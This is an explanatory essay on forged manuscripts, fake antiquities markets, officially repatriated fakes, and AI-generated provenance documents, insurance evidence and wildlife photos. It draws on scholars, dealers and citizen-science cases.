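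Correcting the publications has been slow. The museum's volume and its companion on Schøyen's collection both came out in the summer of 2016. Brill retracted the museum's volume in August 2020 and put it online free of charge, with a notice that the volume's editors disagreed about whether the report had proved forgery beyond doubt. The Schøyen volume's editors had quietly removed nine suspect fragments before publication, and two of the editors have since concluded that at least ten of the 26 manuscripts that remained are also forgeries. In May 2025, Klawans found the book still on sale with no warning on the publisher's website. He listed it with seven articles and chapters that he thinks deserve retraction, and an eighth that may need only a correction.

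### False pieces in the reference set

Specialists use the accepted scrolls as a reference set for dating handwriting, reconstructing damaged lines and counting how many copies of a book existed. Once forgeries enter that set, they affect how scholars judge the other fragments.

Scholars used the Enoch papyrus almost at once to correct the standard 1976 edition of a genuine Enoch manuscript, and by 2005 it had a number in an authoritative collection of the texts. Edward Cook used the Tobit fragment to help reconstruct the lost Aramaic original behind a Greek version. In 2017 Devorah Dimant counted six copies of Tobit from Qumran instead of five because of the Tobit fragment and a second one, which she knew only from another scholar's footnote.

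Martin Abegg, who prepared the scroll texts for a popular Bible program, calculated that the suspect fragments accounted for 179 of its 103,383 biblical word forms, so at most 0.17% were fake. *Dead Sea Scroll Forgeries in Your Favorite Bible Software?* (Evangelical Textual Criticism, 2016) reports his figures and the reply from Årstein Justnes, who was more concerned about the number of manuscripts of each book. Abegg is right about studies that count words, but a few lines of false text raised the number of known copies of Tobit by a fifth.

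Contamination does more harm when accepted forgeries help later ones pass as genuine. The two Tobit fragments seem to be in the same handwriting, and Dimant and the Norwegian scholar Torleif Elgvin independently concluded that they came from one ancient scroll. The two scholars were probably right that one person wrote both fragments, but Elgvin later classed both as forgeries.

Suppose specialists accept a new fragment if its handwriting closely matches that of an accepted one. With invented numbers, if 80% of genuine fragments match and 10% of forgeries do, a match has a likelihood ratio of 8. If one new fragment in five is genuine, a match raises the chance that it is genuine to 67%. But if the specialists have already accepted several works by the same forger, 80% of the forger's new fragments might also match. The ratio then falls to 1, and a matching fragment is still 20% likely to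 be genuine, though specialists who don't know about the accepted forgeries will put the chance at 67%.

The same resemblance helps identify other fakes once one piece is proved false. Justnes told Greshko that when one or two of the fragments turned out to be fake, the others probably were too, because they looked alike and came from the same sources. Abegg called this "guilt by association", and it could lead scholars to reject a genuine fragment that passed through the same dealer. In a later article, Justnes and Rasmussen also questioned four fragments that surfaced before 2002, two of which are in the official edition of the scrolls.

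Kjeldsberg, Justnes and Deborah (2024), in *A Database of Post-2002 Dead Sea Scrolls-like Fragments*, list over 100 suspect fragments and say that they continue to affect research and leading Bible study programs. Generative AI could make this worse wherever editors accept a photograph, as the Eshels did, because a forger would need no old leather or ink and there would be no object to examine under a microscope.

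### A reference set of fakes

To estimate a likelihood ratio, specialists also need to know what fakes look like. The Forging Antiquity project, which Malcolm Choat helped build, collects forged papyri and other portable texts in ink that supposedly came from Egypt. Markers of Authenticity's *Version 2 of the Forging Antiquity Database* (2026) reports that the database grew from 214 records in 2019 to 561 in August 2026. Much of the growth came from Richard Bott's doctoral research on old collections, so it doesn't show that forgery is increasing.

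Of the 272 forgeries on plain papyrus, 147 are crude, with an invented script or real letters in a meaningless order. Museums usually acquired these in bulk in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. A little over a quarter of all the records in the database describe copies of a genuine text. The database is therefore most useful for identifying several forgeries by the same person. Three fake mummy labels, one in Edinburgh and two in the Louvre, share the same errors in copying a genuine label in Paris, which suggests that one person made all three. A specialist who had only one of the labels could have noticed its errors but would not have known that it belonged to a series.

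It also shows that such forgeries are less rare than they seemed. In 2012 the papyrologist Roger Bagnall told *The New York Times* that he knew of no verifiable case of anyone forging an ancient text on papyrus, though he added, "There's always the first." He may have meant a newly composed text that made sense, which is much rarer than gibberish. Davis and colleagues note that the large handbook of papyrology Bagnall edited does not discuss forgery.

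### The Gospel of Jesus's Wife

Bagnall was talking about a small Coptic papyrus in which Jesus says "my wife". Karen King, a historian of Christianity at Harvard, announced it in 2012 and published it in the *Harvard Theological Review* in 2014. Laboratory tests found nothing suspicious, since the papyrus was old and the ink resembled ancient ink. A forger can get both results by writing with soot-based ink on a blank scrap of old papyrus.

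The owner had asked to remain anonymous and had given King papers about the papyrus's earlier history. In 2016 the journalist Ariel Sabar investigated the people and events named in the papers, and identified the owner as a Florida businessman who had once studied Egyptology in Berlin. After reading Sabar's article in *The Atlantic*, King said the papyrus was probably a forgery. Nongbri describes the owner's papers as private texts with some names and dates that nobody could verify. Sabar could still interview people who had known the supposed previous owner, which would not have been possible if the owner had only referred vaguely to a Swiss vault.

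Sabar's inquiry was decisive for King, but many specialists had already made up their minds. Klawans writes that few scholars ever took the papyrus seriously. In April 2014 Christian Askeland showed that a fragment of the Gospel of John from the same owner, apparently in the same handwriting, was also a forgery. Its line breaks matched those of a manuscript published in the 1920s.

King conceded about four years after the papyrus was announced, but the Enoch fragment was in print for 13 years before Davis and colleagues set out the case against it. The difference was probably due to the texts' content. A gospel in which Jesus mentions a wife was bound to meet with scepticism, whereas a few more lines of Genesis or Isaiah were unsurprising. The quality of the forgeries is a less likely explanation, since Davis and Justnes both thought the scroll fragments were poor work.

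### When expert networks work

Manuscript scholars, like volunteer reviewers of wildlife records, often have to judge a photograph supplied by a stranger. Open images helped in both cases. Smithsonian magazine's *Museum of the Bible Acknowledges Five of Its Dead Sea Scrolls Are Forgeries* says that the 2016 edition gave outside scholars their first chance to see the museum's pieces. The edition lent the pieces authority but also opened them to criticism, and in 2017 Davis's *Caves of Dispute* cast doubt on at least six of the 13. But images alone were not enough. A photograph of the Enoch papyrus was available from 2004, and scholars discussed the papyrus at three meetings within a year without identifying it as a forgery.

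Researchers' independence from sellers mattered more than their independence from owners. The museum and Schøyen both paid for research that damaged their own collections, and Loll's terms are an example of how an owner can fund such research without controlling the result. Charlesworth and Fields helped the seller's side, and Fields's advice to the Norwegian scholar would have kept the most important name out of the discussion.

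Specialists also need a place to publish doubts they can't yet prove. Davis posted his comparison of the two collections online in September 2016, according to PaleoJudaica's *Davis questions the authenticity of some DSS fragments* (2016). Justnes had published a list of the suspect fragments on his blog, The Lying Pen of Scribes, the month before. The *Harvard Theological Review* printed a critic's article in the same issue as King's. The Schøyen volume's editors instead left out nine pieces without saying so, and readers did not learn why for another year.

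Even well-informed experts can disagree. In 2017 Yardeni re-examined some of the museum's fragments and again certified them as authentic. Outsiders also can't test fragments that an owner won't hand over. The Lanier Theological Library in Houston bought fragments of the book of Amos from William Kando in 2013 and said in December 2020 that they were genuine. Klawans thinks they resemble the forgeries, and in 2025 he knew of no published tests on them.

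## eBay and the mass production of fake antiquities

The people who bought the scroll fragments were mostly wealthy, and many had scholars to advise them. On eBay, the auction website founded in 1995, anyone could buy a supposedly ancient pot based on a few photographs and a stranger's description. Cheap fakes soon flooded the site. eBay is the closest historical parallel to a market full of AI-made evidence, although the fakes there were the objects themselves, and most came with no papers. Charles Stanish, an archaeologist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), argued in 2009 that the fakes were a good thing because they made looting less profitable, but later evidence gives his argument little support.

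### One archaeologist's estimates

Archaeologists had expected eBay to cause a surge in looting, since diggers could now sell to buyers worldwide. Stanish (2009), in *Forging Ahead*, wrote that many suppliers had instead turned to making fakes, starting around 2000. He estimated that about half of the Andean pieces on the site were real in eBay's first years, but that about 95% were obvious fakes some five years before the article. By 2009, he put obvious fakes at about 30% and probably real pieces at about 5%. He could not judge the remaining 65% from the pictures.

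Obvious fakes had become less common because the workshops had improved, which made an expert's job harder. Of every 100 listings at the earlier date, a specialist could dismiss 95 at a glance and had five left to examine. In 2009 the specialist had 70 left, 14 times as many, with perhaps no more genuine pieces among them.

These are one expert's informal estimates. Stanish had watched eBay for years and sometimes helped US Customs authenticate objects, but he doesn't report counting a sample. He also gave a different account to a *Los Angeles Times* reporter. *Bogus antiquities proliferating on eBay* (Boehm, 2009) reports him saying that, as late as 2000, half the listings were obvious junk and an expert would have to hold the other half to tell whether they were real. He also said that 95% of the listings in 2009 were not real, which fits his article only if nearly all of the uncertain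 pieces were fakes.

Neil Brodie, an archaeologist who studies the antiquities trade, collected some different estimates of how many of eBay's antiquities were genuine. One, cited in *The Internet Market in Pre-Columbian Antiquities* (Brodie 2015), came from a dealer's website in 2013. It put the genuine share at 50% at best for pre-Columbian pieces (those made in the Americas before Columbus) and at 1% for Chinese pieces. The dealer, Bob Dodge of Artemis Gallery, competed with eBay and had no reason to make it look good. An eBay spokesman doubted that fakes were so common, because buyers would have complained. Stanish and Dodge answered that collectors rarely admit to having been fooled.

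### Why making pots paid better than digging for them

The Moche lived on Peru's north coast in the first millennium CE, and collectors prize their painted pottery. In Trujillo, Stanish found a woman selling a Moche-style pot to tourists for $15. An eBay seller offered a similar one as genuine for $223, plus $30 for shipping from Lima. A real one cost about $15,000.

Selling a looted pot used to require a chain of middlemen, a dealer with a shop and a courier who could get it through customs. With eBay, a villager could take a new pot to someone in the next town who had a seller's account, and might earn as much as for a real one. The risk of arrest also fell, since importing a replica is legal if the importer describes it as one. Selling it as ancient is fraud, but victims seldom report it. Erin Thompson, an American scholar of art crime, notes in *Official Fakes* (2019) that buyers of Bulgarian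 fakes rarely complain to police there, because they would be confessing to trying to buy antiquities illegally.

The potters learned quickly. In Pacific Standard's *Indiana Jones and the Temple of eBay*, Stanish describes finding potters in some workshops copying the smallest details from archaeological reports. Their skill impressed him, and many of them sold their work honestly as replicas to people who then resold it as ancient. In a shop in La Paz, he told the owner which of her pots he thought were real, and she told him that one of those was also fake.

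### Tests and guarantees

Thermoluminescence could have exposed many of the pots, but Stanish put its price at up to $400 a sample, and one sample is often not enough. Brodie found that the average pre-Columbian lot on eBay sold for $124 in 2012 and 2013. A $400 test on such a pot would cost the buyer more than a full refund would return if it proved fake. If half of the pots on offer are fakes and sellers always give refunds, a single $400 sample pays for itself only when the pot costs more than $800, and two samples only when it costs more than $1,600.

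Some sellers promised a refund to any buyer who got a letter from a recognised specialist saying the piece was fake. The promise lapsed if the buyer allowed any "destructive" analysis, which included taking a few specks of clay for thermoluminescence dating. Stanish called the guarantee meaningless, because a specialist had no other way to prove the pot was modern. Boehm found a $499.99 clay head whose "lifetime guarantee" expired after 14 days.

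Established dealers told customers to avoid eBay and to look for an unconditional guarantee. Brodie points out that such a guarantee only promises a refund if someone later proves the piece fake, and that the buyer must pay for the proof. The guarantee therefore costs the seller very little unless buyers start testing.

Expert inspection is cheaper but less conclusive. The Mexican Museum in San Francisco reportedly spent $80,000 on the first phase of a review covering about 2,000 pre-Columbian objects, or roughly $40 each. The experts called 83 of them definitely "museum quality" and wanted thermoluminescence tests on 24 more. They classed the rest as decorative, which could mean fake, or genuine but unimportant.

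### The market for lemons

In his 1970 paper "The Market for 'Lemons'", the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain how bad goods can drive good ones out of a market ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). The seller knows whether the car is good and the buyer doesn't, so the buyer offers a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find the price too low and keep their cars. The average car on sale then gets worse, buyers offer still less, and more owners withdraw.

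An example with invented numbers shows how this could work for pots. A genuine pot is worth $1,000 to a buyer and a fake is worth $20 as decoration. Owners of genuine pots will not sell for less than $600. If *q* is the share of pots on sale that are genuine, a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay up to

$$1000q+20(1-q)=20+980q$$

| Genuine share | What a buyer will pay | Will owners of genuine pots sell? |
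|---|---|---|
| 90% | $902 | Yes |
| 70% | $706 | Yes |
| 60% | $608 | Yes, just |
| 50% | $510 | No |
| 5% | $69 | No |

The price falls below $600 when the genuine share drops below about 59%. Every owner of a genuine pot then leaves the market, only fakes remain on sale, and buyers who understand this will pay just $20. Fakes can therefore drive out genuine pots while they are still a minority of the pots on sale.

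Forgers would lose from this too. If 68 fakes are mixed in with 100 genuine pots, buyers will pay $603 for a pot, and a forger who makes one for $15 earns $588. The 69th fake pushes the price just below $600, the owners of genuine pots leave, and forgers then earn $5 on each fake. The forgers as a group would do best to stop at 68, but no single forger has much reason to hold back.

The example assumes that buyers know how many of the pots are fake. If they believe 90% are genuine, they will pay $902 even when the true share is 5%. So adding fakes doesn't lower the price until buyers find out. Brodie found strong online sales in 2011–13 despite many public warnings, and concluded that customers were either unaware of the problem or indifferent to it.

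It also assumes that every owner wants at least $600. A family with an inherited, well-documented pot might, but a looter who needs cash might accept $50. Buyers would still pay that much until the genuine share fell to about 3%. The owners with the best provenance would therefore leave first and the looters last, which is a problem for the theory that fakes put looters out of business. (A looter who can make pots might still prefer to, since a fake is less work than a dig.)

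Akerlof noted that guarantees and brand names can keep such markets going, and so can tests. But if the owner of a $1,000 pot pays $400 to test one sample, he is left with $600, the least he will accept, and testing a second would make the sale pointless. For a $15,000 Moche pot, testing even five samples costs only 13% of the price. Sellers can therefore use tests to distinguish expensive genuine pieces from fakes, but testing mostly costs too much for cheap ones.

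Rothfield (2009), in *'Ancient' artifacts, cyber scams*, applied the lemons model to antiquities soon after Stanish's article came out. Used cars with a warranty sell for more than cars without one, so he expected authenticated antiquities to gain value too. He pointed to the Guennol Lioness, a tiny figure from the ancient Near East that had sold for $57.2 million in 2007. He also thought less scrupulous buyers would pay more for a piece if a middleman could show it came straight from the ground. By then a looter could send a buyer a phone picture from the site. An AI image generator can now produce a similar picture for a fake.

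Dealers described some of the effects the model predicts. Dodge, who sold pieces for $1,000 to $10,000, told Boehm that customers thought he was overcharging because they could find something similar on eBay for $50. Those who bought the $50 piece and discovered it was fake then gave up collecting. Brodie found a similar price gap, with single undocumented ceramics selling for an average of $128 on eBay and $1,558 on dealers' websites, though this is partly because eBay's pieces were generally small.

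### Did the fakes reduce looting?

Stanish reasoned that every $35 "Moche" pot made a real one harder to sell at a good price, and so made digging less worthwhile. His UCLA colleague Christopher Donnan agreed in the Daily Bruin (2009), the university's student newspaper, that convincing fakes might dampen collectors' enthusiasm. Oscar White Muscarella, who had written a book on forgeries from the ancient Near East, disagreed, telling Boehm that rich people with a passion for antiquities will buy them anyway and that only government action would reduce plundering. A reader of the Illicit Cultural Property blog post *What fools the curator also fools the collector* (2009) suggested that collectors would simply move to another kind of antiquity until looters and forgers had spoiled that one too.

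Coin Archaeology, a blog about the coin trade, reported in 2009 that fakes had driven many collectors of ancient coins from eBay to VCoins. That website then hosted about 140 dealers, and fakes were much less common there. Collectors still wanted new finds, and freshly dug coins still appeared on VCoins, while eBay remained the place to get rid of poor-quality ones.

Brodie made the most thorough test of Stanish's account of pre-Columbian antiquities. He recorded eBay sales on 33 days in 2012 and 2013 and followed dealers' websites for three years. He estimated that the market sold about 8,700 lots a year, worth at least $7 million, and that eBay accounted for 61% of the lots but only 9% of the money. He could not tell how many of the lots were fake.

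Of the 478 eBay lots whose location he noted, 452 were already in the United States, and he found no sign that Peruvian sellers were important. The Peruvian branch of MercadoLibre, a Latin American auction site, listed no pre-Columbian antiquities and only a few replicas. This is good evidence that villagers were not selling directly to American collectors on a large scale by then. The lots' locations don't show where the pots were made, since an American seller could have imported replicas.

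Looting continued. Satellite images show damage at two sites in northern Peru between 2003 and 2010, while the workshops were improving. The Antiquities Coalition, an American campaign group, says US agents seized pre-Columbian objects after a tip that someone was trying to sell looted Peruvian antiquities on eBay. Between 2008 and 2012 the US returned more than 4,525 objects to eight Latin American countries. But Brodie acknowledges that nobody has comparable figures from earlier years, so these figures can't show whether looting rose or fell.

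Thompson argues that fakes encourage looting. Diggers can see the price of each fake sold online, and they will either take the piece for genuine or assume that a real one would sell for more. Smugglers also mix fakes into shipments of looted objects to have more to sell. She cites Italian raids in 2011 that found 2,000 looted antiquities together with 3,000 fakes. Coin Archaeology mentions a Bulgarian raid that found about 2,800 genuine coins along with dies for striking fake ones. If the same people sell both, income from the fakes may help pay for the digging. In Bulgaria, looting may also have led to fakes. A police official there said that treasure hunters had emptied the uppermost archaeological layer and that dealers were making up the shortage with forgeries.

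Satellite images show that looters have dug into thousands of Syria's ancient sites since 2012, and the country's head of antiquities estimated that 80% of the seized objects returned to Syria were fakes. *Increase in the looting, illegal sale and illicit trafficking of cultural heritage* (2025), a statement from the International Council of Museums, reports that illegal digging and counterfeiting, especially of coins, were rising there at the same time.

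The fakes did not slow sales either. ATHAR, a project that monitors online black markets, had recorded 1,500 cases of Syrian trafficking since 2012, nearly a third of them in the few months after December 2024. Hürriyet Daily News' *Looting, trafficking of Syrian antiquities soar* quotes ATHAR's co-director, Katie Paul, as saying that a mosaic might once have taken up to a year to sell, while similar pieces now sold within two weeks. Some of these pieces may also be fakes. Hyperallergic's *How Social Media is Allowing for Illegal Antiquities Trafficking* notes that an earlier ATHAR report on Facebook groups did not identify fakes, although its pictures clearly showed many.

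Looters are still working elsewhere. Xinhua's *Egypt seizes 3,391 ancient artifacts intended for illegal trade* (2026) reports that police in the Nile Delta arrested two suspects that November who confessed to illegally digging up the objects. Egyptian examiners judged all the objects authentic.

War and weak policing probably explain much of this, and there might have been even more looting without the fakes. Some potters in Peru may well have given up digging, as Stanish said. He never claimed that looting would end, but he hoped the volume of fakes would put many looters and traffickers out of business, and the later evidence shows no sign of that.

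### His other predictions

Stanish correctly predicted that the fakes would keep improving and that the most expensive dealers would survive. By Brodie's figures, Sotheby's sold only about 35 pre-Columbian lots a year but took 23% of the money.

He also expected scientific tests to become standard for everything bought and sold, which would scare buyers away from pieces that a better test might later expose. That hasn't happened at the cheap end of the market, where, as Thompson wrote in 2019, many pieces still cost less than a test. He told Pacific Standard that people would go back to looting if buyers became wiser and stopped buying fakes, but nobody can check this because buyers never stopped.

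Another hope was that buyers would learn to insist on documents, and so reward honest sellers, but Brodie found no evidence of this. Of 479 eBay lots, 453 had no provenance that a buyer could check. On dealers' websites, undocumented ceramics sold for more on average than those with a documented history from before 1970, though many of the documented pieces were fragments. eBay's American site required a picture of an official document showing legal sale or export, but sellers ignored the rule and eBay did not enforce it.

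### Fakes that governments treated as genuine

Like buyers, police and customs officers struggle to tell fakes from genuine antiquities, but their mistakes carry more authority. Thompson uses the term "official fakes" for forgeries that governments have seized, prosecuted people over or repatriated as genuine antiquities.

The United States returned a silver griffin to Iran in 2013, the year an American president spoke to an Iranian one for the first time since 1979. A collector had bought it for $950,000 after receiving three favourable reports from experts whom the dealer had chosen and paid. Customs officers confiscated it because the dealer had falsely declared that it came from Syria. Muscarella thinks it is a modern fake and says that at least two scholars told the authorities so before the return. In 2015 the United States gave Iraq about 400 objects that soldiers had seized from the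 house of an Islamic State leader. One was a miniature of Berlin's bust of the Egyptian queen Nefertiti, apparently a tourist souvenir with the paint knocked off.

A New York case shows how a claim of looting can itself serve as false provenance. In January 2012 police arrested Arnold-Peter Weiss, a surgeon and coin dealer, after he told an undercover officer that a Greek silver coin valued at $300,000 had been dug up in Sicily a few years earlier. He valued another at more than $2.5 million. Scholars judged the three Sicilian coins in the case genuine, but the prosecutor, Matthew Bogdanos, had them examined under an electron microscope, which showed that they were forgeries. Weiss pleaded guilty to attempted possession of stolen property. Thompson explains that Weiss used the looting story as a selling point because it explained why a coin had no recorded history and made it seem more likely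 to be real. Weiss had paid $250,000 for the first coin, so he was evidently fooled too.

The most serious case began in Pakistan in 2000, when police seized a mummy in a carved coffin with a gold mask. Officials announced it was an ancient Persian princess, and Iran demanded it. Months later, radiocarbon dating showed the woman had died only a few years before. Her neck had been broken, possibly by someone who wanted a body to mummify. Police then opened a murder inquiry but had arrested nobody by the last report Thompson found.

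Critics say a similar mistake occurred in September 2023, when the Manhattan District Attorney's Office returned nine mosaics to Lebanon. Artnet News' *Scholars Claim Roman Mosaics the U.S. Repatriated to Lebanon Are Fakes* reports that Djamila Fellague, of the University of Grenoble, believes eight of them copy well-known mosaics in Sicily, Tunisia, Algeria and Turkey. The prosecutors replied that a court had found the mosaics authentic after considering expert analysis that the critics had not seen. According to MOLA's *Georges Lotfi Collection*, a page in an online archive of looted antiquities, critics also said that some of the mosaics were partly assembled from loose tiles. If so, some of the material could be old even if the designs are modern.

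When officials mistake a fake for a genuine antiquity, they can give it better provenance than a forger could invent, because the record of its seizure and return is authentic and the issuer would confirm it. Thompson suspects that some forgers see the advantage. After Bulgarian police seized 19 stone pieces in the town of Shumen in 2015, outside experts doubted the authenticity of at least one, yet both defendants accepted plea deals with no prison time. Making replicas is legal in Bulgaria, so they might have gone free by proving that the pieces were modern. Thompson guesses that they preferred a conviction because future buyers would take it as evidence that they dealt in genuine antiquities.

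She proposes that investigators ask archaeologists whether objects are authentic before holding a press conference, and that experts from the receiving country approve what goes on display at a handover. She also wants the police to publicise the fakes they find instead of quietly dropping the case. Some collectors may enjoy a small risk of prison, she writes, but "nobody wants the world to know that they are a fool." Publicity would help bring about the effect Stanish hoped for, since fakes can only put off buyers who have heard about them.

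Thompson also proposes that prosecutors tell defendants early on that they can defend themselves by proving their objects are fake. A dealer might then get a genuine piece declared fake, escape the charge and later sell it as ancient. To prevent this, she would have prosecutors drop or reduce the charge only if the defendant gave up the objects.

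## AI-made ownership papers and wildlife records, 2025–2026

Most antiquities on eBay came without papers, since forging them took more work than a cheap pot was worth. By late 2025, art insurers were reporting ownership papers made with chatbots. The claim they described in most detail involved paintings, but the same software can write a certificate for a vase as easily. For fossils, the closest parallel is the wildlife photograph. A photo of a bird, like the specimens Gupta sent his co-authors, helps map a species only if somebody really found the animal at the stated place.

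### One description for dozens of paintings

In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that people were using AI to make false papers for artworks (retold in Wilkins, *AI Is a Godsend for Criminals Forging Fake Art*). Olivia Eccleston, a fine art broker at the insurance firm Marsh, told the newspaper that chatbots were helping fraudsters forge sales invoices, valuations, provenance documents and certificates of authenticity. Harry Smith of the valuation firm Gurr Johns said forgers no longer needed to invent an expert professor because AI would do it for them, according to ArtDependence's *Frauders use AI to make Fake Art seem Real* (2025).

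The most detailed case was an insurance claim for a collection of decorative paintings. A loss adjuster, who investigates claims for insurers, received dozens of convincing valuation certificates, then noticed that different paintings had identical descriptions. Fakti's *Fraudsters are using AI to generate art authenticity documents* (2025) and MEXC's *AI fraudsters forge art authenticity docs, rattling galleries and insurers* (2025) both give this version, and ForkLog's *AI Utilised for Forging Art Documentation* attributes the repetition to an oversight by the claimant. Wilkins instead attributes the discovery to the files' metadata, hidden details such as a file's creation date and the program used to make it. Both explanations may be true, but having more accounts of one doesn't make it more likely, because they all retell one newspaper article.

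Wilkins also writes that the adjuster concluded the entire collection was fake. The identical descriptions are good evidence against the certificates but weaker evidence against the paintings. An owner who had lost the real receipts might forge new ones, as sellers of genuine but looted antiquities have done.

The claimant could have avoided the mistake by asking the software already available for a separate description of each painting. Grace Best-Devereux, a claims adjuster at Sedgwick, told the newspaper that she might soon be unable to look at a document and decide that "the text looks wrong, and I need to investigate this further".

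MEXC's account also mentions false stamps, false ledger numbers and a signature that AI had invented. Such details make a document more convincing but also easier to check, since someone can compare a ledger number with the firm's own ledger. Insurers are in a better position than museums to check documents, because a recent valuation should have a living valuer who can confirm it, whereas museums can't ask a collector from the 1920s.

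### Owners who asked a chatbot

Some of the false histories came from owners who believed them. Wilkins explains that collectors had used AI to search reference databases for their works, and the software had made up results. An analyst at the art research firm Flynn & Giovani called AI "quite conniving" because it has to produce an answer and will guess if it has enough information to work with. The word is misleading if it suggests a plan to deceive, but the owner still ends up with a false provenance and no reason to doubt it.

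A fraudulent ownership history looks the same on paper as one an honest owner got from a chatbot, so an insurer's simplest test is to ask how the owner obtained it. An owner who was misled can show the chatbot's answer and will probably accept a correction, while a fraudster is more likely to produce another document. Made-up references can also be easy to check. If a chatbot cites a page in an exhibition catalogue, someone can look it up. But an honest owner may be more persuasive in person than a fraudster, and may have a real receipt for the most recent purchase, which makes the invented earlier history easier to believe.

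Nobody has published a rate for either kind of case. The brokers and adjusters described examples they had seen, but not what share of all claims had AI-made papers. Figures from 2026 don't provide a rate either. *Is Canada's art scene ready for AI?* (Karamali, 2026) reports in a caption that a Toronto art fraud firm had removed more than 50 forgeries of the Canadian painter Norval Morrisseau from the market that year. The caption doesn't mention AI, and forgers were copying Morrisseau long before chatbots existed.

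### Accidents that never happened

Insurers outside the art market have faced the same problem on a larger scale. *Accidents that never happened* (Gaweda, van Es and colleagues, 2025), a report from the consulting firm Milliman, warned that criminals were using generative AI to make convincing accident photos and police reports. France and Budworth (2026), of the law firm DWF, argue in *How AI is making insurance fraud harder to detect* that AI has made organised insurance fraud faster, cheaper and more sophisticated.

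The two kinds of evidence need different checks. An insurer can ask the police whether they wrote a report. A photo of a dented car has no issuer to ask, but somebody can go and look at the car. An insurer that settles claims from photos alone skips this check to save money.

The best available total comes from the British insurer Aviva, which reported more than 18,000 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, according to the trade publication Life Insurance International. The publication calls AI a key contributing factor but doesn't say how many claims involved it, and the total also includes faked crashes and exaggerated claims. The average suspect claim was worth about £13,000, enough to pay for some investigation, whereas a single laboratory test cost more than most of the pots on eBay.

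The same publication cites a 2026 survey in which 9.6% of British commercial insurance brokers chose the rise of AI as their greatest threat, up from 5.2% a year earlier. These figures don't measure fraud, because brokers could have chosen AI for other reasons, such as competition from automated services.

Insurance Times' *Fakes are becoming more sophisticated and easier to come by* describes how investigators at McLarens, a firm of loss adjusters, used to look for handwriting imprints on paper, consult handwriting experts and test the ink. They now rely on metadata and on software that looks for digital manipulation, and the firm planned to try an AI tool for analysing documents during 2024. A scan of a dealer's invoice also rules out the older tests.

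Suspicion also harms honest claimants. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI* that Sarah Durkin, director of investigation at the adjusters Woodgate & Clark, worries that people are dismissing genuine footage as AI. In an invented example, 1,000 people support their claims with video and 40 of the videos are fabricated. If adjusters reject 90% of the fabricated videos and 5% of the genuine ones, they turn down 36 fraudsters and 48 honest claimants. If fabrication is still rare, a small increase in suspicion could therefore do more harm than the fraud.

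### A mantis and a willow tit that didn't exist

iNaturalist is a website and app on which people post photos of wild plants and animals with a place and date, and other users identify them. If enough users agree, the record can become "research grade", and scientists use such records to map where species live. *Is conservation AI ready?*, a study of automated species identification in Colombia, points out that this label is the community's judgement of the data. It doesn't mean that anybody has examined a specimen.

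Kris Anderson, an independent mantis specialist who has made more than 26,000 identifications on iNaturalist, noticed a photo there of a dead leaf mantis, an insect that looks like a withered leaf. The user who posted it said it came from a tropical forest in Malaysia. Ryan writes in *The Creatures Born From Code* that the head, antennae and body pattern had features Anderson had never seen. Anderson concluded that an AI tool had generated the picture, and iNaturalist has since removed it. It was the second fake mantis Anderson had written about in six months.

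Anderson's first article, *Synthetic Species* (2026), called on the International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature, which sets the rules for naming animals, to ban AI-generated images from taxonomy. Users on iNaturalist's forum were unimpressed. In the thread *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat*, one objected that the article was a self-published opinion piece about a single observation. That is a fair criticism of any claim that the problem is widespread, but the mantis in that observation was still fake.

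Features that no specialist has seen before could mean that a photo is fake or that the species is new, and an expert may find it difficult to tell which. With a physical insect, other specialists could examine the legs and wings and extract DNA. A generated photo comes with no insect to examine, so a careful expert can only decline to accept it and wait for a specimen.

In November 2025 somebody posted a photo to a Scottish birding site of a willow tit at a feeder in north-east Scotland, where the small black-capped bird is extremely rare. Alexander Lees, a bird ecologist at Manchester Metropolitan University, recognised the photo as a fake because the bird's feet and beak were deformed. He told Ryan that the photo had almost been convincing enough to fool some ornithologists.

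### The oriole that became a blackbird

In one case, nobody meant to deceive anyone. iNaturalist received what seemed to be the first record from central Brazil of a red-winged blackbird, a common North American species. The user had photographed an epaulet oriole, a common local bird, and asked an AI tool to improve the picture. According to The Next Web's *A rare bird appeared in Brazil. AI had put it there*, the tool added features of the blackbird. iNaturalist has since hidden the image.

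Lees and colleagues, including iNaturalist staff, described the case in a commentary in *Nature Ecology & Evolution* in July 2026. They also tried it themselves, giving Google's Gemini 3 a genuine photo of an epaulet oriole and the instruction "make this look better". The photo came from the Macaulay Library, the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's archive of wildlife recordings. The result looked almost exactly like a red-winged blackbird, which belongs to a different genus. The team expected it to fool both expert ornithologists and image-recognition software. eBird, the lab's database of bird sightings, reproduces the pictures.

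They also asked Gemini to generate a photo of a blackbird from scratch, specifying a lichen-covered branch, a bright blue sky and the look of a 500 mm lens. The only oddity they noticed was that the bird seemed to have fewer than the expected 12 tail feathers.

The photographer in Brazil had recorded a real bird with the correct place and date, but the altered image made the record false. A buyer might make an old snapshot of a vase misleading in the same way by asking software to sharpen it. If the software redrew the painted figures, the snapshot would no longer match the vase, and it might match a different one.

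eBird's own examples include a subtler change. Somebody ran a photo of a grasshopper sparrow through an AI enhancement tool. The tool removed the food in the bird's bill, drew a false lower bill in its place and added a dark stripe beside the throat that many sparrows have but this species lacks. eBird warns that curators could find such a change very hard to detect. Nothing about the place would have alerted them, unlike with a North American blackbird in Brazil.

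### How many false records there are

Lees thinks retouched photos are probably much more common than wholly invented ones. The Next Web reports that his team found several hundred suspect images across iNaturalist, the Macaulay Library and the Brazilian site WikiAves. On iNaturalist, about 1,400 of more than 610 million images carried an AI flag, and users had marked roughly 600 of those as fully generated. That is a little over two flags per million images, which is a minimum because users don't flag fakes they haven't noticed.

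Other reports don't add independent evidence. *AI-Enhanced Bird Photos Undermine Scientific Research* (2026), an entry in the OECD's list of AI incidents, describes the same kind of contamination and gives a similar figure of hundreds of images. Its summary is labelled "AI generated".

Stolen photos are still a bigger problem than AI-made ones. A contributor to another forum thread, *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy*, counted 12 pages of AI flags on iNaturalist against 422 pages of copyright flags, but added that the AI flag was new and that people were mostly catching the obvious fakes. A stolen photo at least shows a real animal, though the location given for it may be false.

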